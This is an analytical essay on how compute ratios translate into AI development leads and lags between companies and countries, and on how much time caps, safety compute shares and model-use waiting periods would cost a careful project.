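If a project's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a compute ratio of nine to one is a lead of about 19 months, and 3.5 to one is a lead of about 11. But Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity worldwide has been doubling only every nine months since 2024. If the leader's compute grew at that rate, the same ratios would mean leads of 29 and 16 months.

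| Compute ratio | Lead if compute doubles every six months | Lead if it doubles every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 3.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 2 to 1 | 6.0 months | 9.0 months |
| 3.5 to 1 | 10.8 months | 16.3 months |
| 5 to 1 | 13.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 7 to 1 | 16.8 months | 25.3 months |
| 9 to 1 | 19.0 months | 28.5 months |

Neither column is right for every case, because a leading company's compute can grow faster than the world's while the company's share is rising. Parrack calls America's lead in compute "multiyear", which fits the last column's figure for a nine-to-one ratio better than the middle column's. For a pooled Chinese project, the middle column gives 3.5 to 6 months. That is close to the lag of three to six months in the AI Futures Project's scenario, which the group attributes to pooling.

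These leads look backwards, as a lag does, and are not catch-up times.

### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, with *closed* models, which people can use only through the developer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the lag between them roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States.

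Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the time between the first day a public closed model reached a given score or better on a general index and the release of each major open-weight model with that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched a Claude model that was then 64 days old. Earlier releases lagged by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 95 days (Kimi K3) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1).

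By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Lags measured this way rise by a day each day and drop at the next release. A developer that released a model every four months, each 64 days behind at release, would be between two and six months behind, and about four months on average.

Four months is also the average lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models since January 2026, using its own capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag, 4.4 months, using METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete half the time. Task length is the time the task takes a person. At any given date, closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could.

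The lag has been longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Barry's comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro, so timing partly explains the difference between the lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity and three months in general.

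| What trails the leading closed models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, general index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, average on a general index (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models, length of tasks (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity (AISI) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
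| Chinese developers in general (Freedom Frequency) | November 2026 | 6 to 9 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Mozilla found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, which was three months in 2025, has since risen to four. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for the whole period, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. Once the leaders get nearly everything right on an old test, followers can close the gap on it without catching up on harder work.

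### Why the lag is shorter than the lead in compute

A compute lead of 11 to 29 months goes with a model lag of three to nine months, partly because methods improve. If both projects learn each improvement at the same time, the follower's lag is the time the leader took to multiply its effective compute (compute times software efficiency) by the compute ratio. If compute quadruples each year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. It then takes six months to grow 3.5-fold and 10.6 months to grow ninefold. If compute instead doubles every nine months and software efficiency still triples each year, these figures are 7.4 and 13 months.

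At Parrack's company ratio of 3.5 to one, a lag of six or seven months is about what one should expect when methods spread immediately. A lag of three or four months needs further explanation, and so would a lag of six to nine months if the true ratio between the leading companies were nine to one.

Diffusion must be fairly fast for this to work. If the follower's methods were six months old, the expected lag at a compute ratio of 3.5 to one would rise from 6 to 8.7 months. The AI Futures Project thinks methods do leak quickly, and that this is why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of one another. Distillation can shorten the lag further. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but analysts cited in the article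 also credit the companies' own gains in efficiency.

Those gains are easy to overstate when a follower has more chips than outsiders think. Early reports put the cost of DeepSeek's R1 model at $6 million. The AI Futures Project cites a later analysis that put it at about $1.6 billion, much of it for chips DeepSeek had bought just before export controls took effect. Outsiders can make the same mistake by overlooking rented chips. If a company's rival actually has twice its compute rather than 3.5 times, the company's expected lag is 3.3 months even without special efficiency.

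How companies divide their compute could have as large an effect. An American company that serves far more customers may have a smaller share of its chips left for training. If a follower has 3.5 times less compute but puts twice the share into its best model, the ratio of training compute is only 1.75 to one, and the expected lag falls from six months to 2.7. This explanation fits RAND's observation that export controls hamper a whole industry more than they hamper any single training run.

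Weak returns to compute are a less obvious explanation than they seem. If extra chips do little to improve a model, the follower loses little by having fewer, but the leader also gains little from month to month. With no other source of progress, the two effects cancel out, and the lag is still 11 months at 3.5 to one. Weak returns shorten the lag only when shared methods drive much of the progress. For example, if quadrupling compute helps only as much as doubling software efficiency, and software efficiency still triples each year, the expected lag falls from six months to 4.2. Mertens and colleagues' finding that compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier makes this unlikely to be the main cause, at least for the period to early 2025. (How compute affects the speed of research is a separate matter.)

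Some of the shortfall may not be real, because developers can train for benchmarks whose questions are public, which can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same applied to Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be nearly six months behind instead of three. Private benchmarks can also overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and poor hosting can lower the scores.

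Unreleased models can also make the measured lag too short, if the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a leader uses a model internally for two months before release and its follower releases immediately, a public lag of three months is really five. If the follower also delays release, the error is the difference between the two delays.

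A partial test of what keeps the lag short may be under way. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Washington and the American AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from the current three to six months to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the possible limit. If the restrictions work and the lag still stays near three or four months through 2027, neither imported chips nor distillation can have been keeping it short. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most.

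### Leads among American companies

American companies are a useful comparison because they can all buy the same chips and hire from one another. The company with the most compute does not always have the best model. The AI Futures Project thought Google probably had the most compute, with 1.5 to 3 times OpenAI's share. But when Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Epoch AI scored it at 166 on its general index, behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at 169. Google had not been that close to the lead since February.

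Argon's score equalled Claude Fable 5.1's, which came out six weeks earlier, so by Raschka's method Google was at least six weeks behind. Google does not use all its chips for AI, and the ratio of its research compute to OpenAI's may have been much smaller than the ratio of their total compute. Still, a project with more chips evidently can't assume it will be ahead.

Amazon, one of the largest cloud companies, is further behind. Raschka found that Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the leading closed models when Amazon released it on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months closer, even though its developer, Moonshot, is a Chinese start-up. Amazon may have stronger closed models, but Ergo shows that access to chips is not enough to keep a company's released models near the frontier.

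The lead also passes from one company to another. In November, according to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI equates an eight-point gap with a lag of about four months for open-weight models, so five points correspond to roughly two and a half months. Leads of that size between American companies are not much shorter than the measured American lead over China, even though the companies' differences in compute are much smaller.

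None of these comparisons separates careful from careless projects. Chinese and American companies differ in their access to chips, and open and closed developers differ in how they release models, but companies in any of these groups may take many precautions or few. Most of the followers have also been trying to catch up as fast as they could, which a careful project might not do. A better test would compare companies with similar access to chips and known differences in how much compute they give up for safety, but the available figures are too rough. The AI Futures Project estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 per cent of the world's compute, and that twofold uncertainty alone is enough to change the expected lag by more than three months.

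## How much faster research goes with more compute

A careful project with a fifth of its rival's research compute does research at more than a fifth of its rival's speed. This is because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and the extra experiments that more compute allows are usually less promising than a project's first choices. If R times the compute gives R^e times the research speed, the exponent e is called the *research elasticity*. Earlier calculations used Gan's value of 0.5 for e.

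Nobody has measured the elasticity directly, but several forecasters have estimated it or given figures that imply it. Parrack's figures of 3.5 times the compute and 1.9 times the research speed, which are for companies with equally good models, imply

e = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 = 0.51

The AI Futures Project estimates from interviews and polling of AI researchers that ten times as much compute for experiments increases research effort about 2.5-fold, an elasticity of 0.40. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses an elasticity of 0.45 but finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

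In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) get a higher figure from company budgets. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending should equal its elasticity. They guess that compute makes up 59 to 75 per cent of leading companies' combined spending on compute and researchers, which gives a central estimate of 0.67.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | With 10 times | With one fifth |
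|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 0.40 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| Redwood Research | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.48 |
| Parrack | 0.51 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.44 |
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.67 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 0.34 |

The AI Futures Project's estimate covers only the compute used for experiments, while Parrack's also covers the chips that run AI researchers. One would expect Parrack's to be higher, because more chips for both purposes means more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

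The choice among these figures matters less for a follower that is already far behind in compute than for a project that wants to use extra chips to pull ahead. The careful project from the section on diffusion starts six months behind with a fifth of its rival's research compute and learns nothing from the rival. After a year it is 11.7 months behind at an elasticity of 0.40 and 13.9 months behind at 0.67. If the United States did research with twice China's compute, as Parrack proposes, it would gain about four months of progress a year at the lower elasticity and seven at the higher one.

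### What happens when compute falls tenfold

The elasticity covers only the discovery of better methods, but a project with fewer chips also needs longer to train models that use those methods. Simulations from 2026 with the AI Futures Project's takeoff model include both effects. They compare two versions of the same company from the moment it reaches some milestone. In one version its research compute stops growing, and in the other it falls to a tenth and stays there. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI researchers and training runs. The second version takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. With an elasticity of 0.40 alone, it would take only 2.5 times as long.

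The difference arises because a new algorithm doesn't improve training that has already happened. Suppose a company has trained a model with 100 units of effective compute and then discovers a method that doubles its software efficiency. The old training still counts as 100 units, so the company has to add 50 units of physical compute with the new method to reach 200. This takes five months at 10 units a month, or 50 months with a tenth of the chips. Multiplying software efficiency by physical compute would instead put the model at 200 units immediately.

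The repeated-run formula treats new methods the same way, but it takes the rate of software progress as given. Here the rate depends on the project's own compute. The formula below is reconstructed from the model's assumptions.

Let R be the factor by which compute differs between the two versions, and let N be the factor by which the poorer one is slower at the same level of capability. Effective compute grows at the rate

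growth rate = software efficiency × training compute ÷ effective compute so far

At equal capability, both versions have accumulated the same effective compute. The version with more compute trains with R times as many chips but advances only N times as fast, so the other version reaches the same capability later, with less training but R/N times the software efficiency. When R is 10 and N is 6, its software is about 1.67 times as efficient.

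Those better methods take extra effort to find. Suppose the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises with software efficiency to the power b. The poorer version then has R^e times less research effort and faces a problem (R/N)^b times as hard. With a constant number of chips, effective compute eventually grows at the same rate as software efficiency, so

N = R^e × (R/N)^b

which gives

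N = R^((e + b)/(1 + b))

If b is close to zero, N is R^e, and only the slower research matters. If b is very large, software hardly improves and N is R, the full tenfold slowdown. The original analysis gives the same two limits. If e is 0.40, a sixfold slowdown implies a b of about 1.7, so each doubling of software efficiency makes the next gain about 3.3 times as hard.

| b | Slowdown with one tenth of the compute, e = 0.40 | Slowdown with 3.5 times less, e = 0.40 | Slowdown with 3.5 times less, e = 0.51 |
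|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.40 | 2.58 |
| 1.7 | 6.0 | 2.65 | 2.79 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Very large | 10 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one, the company with less compute therefore needs 1.9 times as long to make a given discovery when both companies start with the same methods and models. On the fuller account, it needs about 2.65 times as long to get from one level of capability to the next using only its own discoveries, with an 80 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1 in the simulations. If its rival took 12 months to do this, it would need about 32 months, rather than the 23 implied by research speed alone.

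These are long-run figures. Immediately after a tenfold cut in chips, research slows tenfold, because the company is using the same methods with a tenth of the chips. Progress then partly recovers as better methods accumulate. A project that has always had few chips is already past the initial drop, but one that suddenly moves most of its chips out of research still has to go through it.

The simulated slowdown is a little smaller, about fivefold, if the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a company's coding. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress, and the elasticity is from a poll. The model also treats progress as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes have to start again, which takes a project with few chips far longer, so the true slowdown is probably somewhat larger.

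### Whether AI researchers can replace chips

The estimates above describe companies that still employ many human researchers. During a takeoff, AI labour could grow a thousandfold while the supply of chips hardly changes. If the AI researchers could make progress with fewer experiments, a shortage of chips would slow a project less than it does now. Otherwise, chips would be the only scarce input, and the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute would rise towards one.

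Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studies the question with a standard formula from economics. With compute and labour measured relative to their present amounts,

research speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ describes how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When ρ is zero, research speed is the square root of the product of compute and labour, and enough labour can produce any speed. When ρ is below zero and compute is fixed, even infinite labour cannot make research more than 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast as it is today.

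The table applies the formula to a thousandfold increase in labour with no additional chips. The last column gives the research elasticity after this increase, starting from 0.5 in every row.

| ρ | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling | Elasticity of compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | None | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times | 0.67 |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times | 0.80 |
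| −0.4 | 4.9 times | 5.7 times | 0.94 |
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times | 1.00 |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used a figure of −0.4 from American manufacturing, which would limit AI research to about six times its present speed.

Forethought considers estimates from factories a poor guide because they come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, and a takeoff would change it by orders of magnitude. The estimates also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. The median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Like Eth and Davidson, Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. It settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, and estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective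 training compute grows 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

Even this fairly optimistic range would be bad for a careful project with few chips, because progress could be very fast for everyone and still depend more on the compute ratio than it does today. At a ρ of −0.2, the elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.8 as labour grows a thousandfold, so a project that loses a tenth of its chips does research 8 per cent slower instead of 5 per cent.

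The AI Futures Project has claimed that 1,000 times the research talent would give only 25 times the speed. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.04, between the first two rows of the table, so the group is no more pessimistic than Forethought on this point. The AI Futures Project's model has a much stricter limit on coding, where 100 times the labour only doubles research effort and no amount of labour can increase it more than 15-fold, so most of the gain from better AI researchers would have to come from their research taste rather than their coding.

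The ceilings also depend on the assumption that labour and chips limit research equally at present. For a company with the same chips but only one slow researcher, the formula with a ρ of −0.2 implies that adding billions of superhuman colleagues could make research only 32 times as fast, but hiring an ordinary staff would surely speed it up by more than that. If today's companies are already short of either input, the true ceiling could be far from the one in the table.

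Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading companies, who were asked to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. Its main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably become a bottleneck. The interviews are weak evidence for any particular estimate of how much compute speeds up research, though, because only five people took part and they had to imagine having 900 times their present labour.

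### Whether experiments have to be large

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of how easily labour and compute can replace each other in frontier AI research. In their baseline model, labour can replace compute easily. Their second model accounts for the fact that experiments at the scale of the best models need more compute as those models grow. In that model, labour can replace almost no compute, so adding researchers without adding chips would contribute almost nothing. Which result applies depends on whether useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs.

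Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable algorithmic advances need a large scale. Josephson's team tested known methods on a small version of the language model GPT-2. Three methods that help at any scale were together worth about 3.5 times as much compute. From a review of the literature, the team estimates that methods that need a large scale gave gains of 10 to 50 times or more. But nearly all of those gains come from the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, and its derivatives. One invention is too small a sample to show how the next large gain will arrive.

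Forethought objected in 2025 that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. The number of experiments near that size has therefore fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments of leading companies now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to show which methods work at scale. Josephson thereby defends the importance of compute but concedes that researchers can learn from experiments well below full size.

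A year later, Davidson (2026) argued in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the effect on forecasts is probably small. If a method works better at larger scale, measurements taken while training runs are growing exaggerate how much it would help with a fixed number of chips. But companies probably compare each year's methods with the previous year's, and compute grows by a limited amount in a year. In Davidson's invented example, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times, and one that holds compute constant gives 2.5.

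A careful project also gains less from borrowed methods when their benefit grows with scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a method is worth 1.1 times as much compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as much in a run of 10²⁵. If the benefit rises by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a project that trains with a fifth of its rival's 10²⁵ operations gains a factor of about 3.3. Its disadvantage in effective compute is then six to one instead of five to one, even though it knows everything its rival knows.

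### When the growth of compute slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the opposite assumption to Forethought's: that only compute for experiments limits the discovery of algorithms. Their scale of capability is METR's measure of task length, known as the *time horizon*. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's research compute also grew exponentially. In their model,

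growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)

and software efficiency in the long run grows in proportion to the compute for experiments. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, so does everything that depends on them. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. When the number of human researchers also matters and continues to grow, the reduction is about 45 per cent instead of 50.

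Small differences in growth add up to long delays. Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. They find that this slowdown delays the point at which models can do month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years.

They tested one part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the methods stay the same and only the size of the training run varies. Time horizon rose with compute as the model requires across about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

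The coefficient of 0.454 can be used to check the compute ratios in the previous section. With the same methods, 3.5 times the training compute should give a time horizon 3.5^0.454, or 1.77, times as long. Mozilla measured a ratio of 1.74 between closed and open models. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows the true compute ratio between those developers, but it is consistent with methods spreading quickly. If the follower had to discover every method itself, the model would predict a threefold difference in time horizon.

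In this model, a project with a fifth of its rival's compute improves just as fast as the rival on any given date, as long as both projects' compute grows at the same rate. It keeps pace because it is working on easier problems that its rival solved long ago. This is consistent with the simulated slowdown, which compares the projects at the same level of capability with both projects' chips held constant. Under those conditions, the smaller project is several times slower.

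Whitfill and colleagues assume that labour never limits research, so their model excludes the kind of software-driven acceleration that Forethought discusses. The AI Futures Project's model allows this acceleration, but compute still matters a lot in it. With Kokotajlo's parameters, stopping the growth of training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays fully automated coding from 2030 to 2039.

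Recent progress at Anthropic puts strict proportionality in doubt. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubling in the company's pace of progress. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the benchmark analysis used, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

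Training compute is only part of research compute, however. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did so in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to less than half. Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, illustrates why. To double the speed of software progress, researchers must work 3.5 times as fast if their compute stays on its old path, but only twice as fast if their compute doubles too. Tadepalli infers the increase in chips from Anthropic's incentives, so the argument is better evidence of how much research compute could have mattered than of how much it did.

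Broader economic work hasn't proved the bottleneck either. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list experimental compute among several inputs that could become bottlenecks and stop AI progress from feeding on itself. They roughly calculate that this feedback is getting stronger but is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without more chips or people. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is less than overwhelming.

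### How to measure the elasticity

The effects of more chips and better researchers are hard to separate in company records because companies increase both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose randomly assigning compute budgets to teams of researchers and measuring how much each team improves the software. If teams with ten times the usual budget made 2.5 times as much progress, the elasticity would be 0.40, and if they made 4.7 times as much, it would be 0.67.

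The teams would need equally good staff and AI assistants, and they could not share results until the end. The fairest way to score them would be by how much compute their methods save in a large training run, since methods that look good at small scale may fail there. To test whether labour can replace chips, some teams would also get many more AI researchers without a larger budget. If ρ is near zero, their progress should keep rising with the number of researchers, whereas if ρ is −0.4, it should soon level off.

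Such an experiment would be expensive. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing methods at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have. The experiment would also measure the elasticity for a team, which may differ from that for a company because a company's teams can divide up a problem or duplicate each other's work. A short trial would miss discoveries that build on earlier ones. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

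Companies could narrow the range sooner by publishing what they already know. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, the split of research spending among staff, data, experiments and AI labour, and the share of advances that AI produces. Davidson would also have them report how well each year's methods perform with the previous year's compute. But companies have a commercial reason to keep these numbers private. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

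## What being careful costs in compute and time

Safety work and self-imposed limits reduce the compute a careful project can use to catch up, so the ratio that matters is

safety-adjusted compute ratio = (its compute × its capability research share) ÷ (its rival's compute × its rival's share)

Suppose two projects have equal compute. The careful one puts 15 per cent into capability research and its rival puts in 64 per cent, as in Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure. The rival then has 4.3 times as much research compute and, with a research elasticity of 0.5, does research about 2.1 times as fast. If the careful project learns nothing from its rival and also has to train its models with fewer chips, it takes about 3.1 times as long to get from one level of capability to the next. The 3.1 figure assumes that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem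 with dry tinder* cites a fivefold estimate, which would give 2.8.

The table keeps the shares at 15 and 64 per cent and varies the total compute.

| Careful project's total compute, relative to its rival's | Research compute | Research speed | Speed of progress, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Equal | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
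| 9 times | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

A project this careful needs 4.3 times its rival's total compute to match the rival's research compute. The leading American company Parrack describes has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, so it would fall slightly short.

Few precautions take this much compute or time. Astral Codex Ten describes the effect of concrete safety rules on the race with China as so small that "even the sign is uncertain". A project that gave up 2 per cent of its research compute would do research only 1 per cent slower.

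The shares can also overstate or understate the sacrifice. Some safety research improves capabilities too, and the AI Futures Project assumes that a 25 per cent safety share advances them as much as 5 per cent spent on them directly. If the careful project with 15 per cent also spent 25 per cent on safety, the ratio would fall from 4.3 to 3.2. But safer methods may need more compute for the same result. Larsen and Dean give the example of avoiding *neuralese*, in which a model reasons in internal numbers that people can't read. The AI Futures Project imagines companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If software improves threefold a year, a company that did this alone would give up 25 months of software progress.

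### Caps, minimum shares and waiting periods

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety work that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies secretly spent it all on capabilities, and rise once the rules worked. The proposal assumes that safety research also helps capabilities somewhat, so a company that used to spend 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities would have the equivalent of 10 per cent. Its research would be 2.5 times slower, and its progress about 4.2 times slower.

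In November Larsen and Dean proposed capping capability research instead. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to adopt a more durable policy.

To estimate such delays, the AI Futures Project normally runs its takeoff model with and without a limit and compares the dates at which AI reaches each milestone. A simpler calculation shows what a delay of a year implies. If progress takes 3.1 times as long under the cap, a milestone that was t months away is now 3.1t months away, so

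delay = 2.1 × t

A 12-month delay means that t is 5.7, so the milestone would have arrived in late June 2027 at full speed. This fits the group's forecasts. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's human researchers is May 2027 and that the others' medians are later that year. By the same formula, the cap would delay a milestone due in mid-May by about nine months and one due in mid-October by about 20 months.

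A cap that starts later delays the same milestone less. If it began in April, a milestone due in late June would arrive only about six months late. SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, would impose a cap from April 2027, at a percentage not yet set. It would also make companies wait before using new models for AI research. Lifland and colleagues think the bill could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". They worry that companies could get around both limits by doing research with models trained on fewer than 10²⁵ operations, which the bill exempts. Independent checks of companies' compute reports would not start until October 2028.

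If a cap applies to two companies that used to spend the same share on research, the compute ratio between them stays the same. A company that complies loses ground only to rivals that evade the cap or are not covered by it.

Anthropic has imposed two milder limits on itself. Parekh reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated the effect of both limits with the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the effect of 14-day and 60-day waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

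| Limit | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent cap from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | Takeoff | 1 year |
| 60 to 90-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
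| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The waits add up because they apply to each new model. They still slow research fairly little because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Postponing a training run slows a company even less, because it keeps experimenting in the meantime and starts the run with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the unused improvements a "software overhang" and warns that they could lead to a sudden burst of progress or that China could steal them.

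The timing of a limit also matters. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant cap gains most of its time early in a takeoff, when models are relatively weak. The group would prefer to gain time later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety. But Gan finds that, in a scenario where the follower keeps racing, rules that slow the leader late in the takeoff reduce the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raise the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up when capabilities are high. A careful leader with a close rival therefore has a reason to slow down early. Minimum shares for customers and safety spread the delay more evenly.

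### When to spend compute on safety

Safety research slows a project down only if it uses compute that would otherwise go to capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares this with taking the compute from customers, which does not delay any new capability.

Gan's numbers come from a scenario, not measurements. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to match the project's judgment that regulation could reduce the risk to 40 per cent. In this scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff, about two months' worth. Also allowing cuts to capability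 research improves the result by less than one percentage point.

If this is roughly right, a project can gain a good deal of safety by giving up sales rather than time. That is attractive for a project that is behind, provided it can do without the revenue.

Gan also recommends a larger safety share early in the takeoff, relative to the share for customers, because what researchers learn early makes every later model safer, and compute for customers becomes more valuable as models improve. But Gan's model assumes that safety learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. Researchers learn as much from a 5 per cent share early on as from the same share six months later, when it means twice as many chips. Similarly, a project with a fifth of its rival's compute learns as much about safety as the rival if both devote the same share to it. If safety research needs large experiments,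 the smaller project would have to devote a larger share to learn as much.

Some companies also have little customer compute to take. In Gan's scenario, once capability research uses more than 64 per cent of a company's compute, customers lose less if the company cuts that research than if it takes more compute from them directly. Gan cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. But Gan measures the loss in customer services. A project trying to catch up would care more about lost time, so it might still prefer to take the compute from customers.

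*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a much larger sacrifice, in which a project first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because Gan assumes that compute quadruples every year, a project that starts a year late can do the same research with an eighth of its compute instead of half. It can use the rest for safety, and it reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late.

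In the scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. The project serves no customers for the first two years, and over five years customers lose 13 per cent of the value of its services. The 8 per cent figure applies if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep the monthly risk under a fixed ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes in the main scenario, 7.5 months of safety research would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 per cent of the value.

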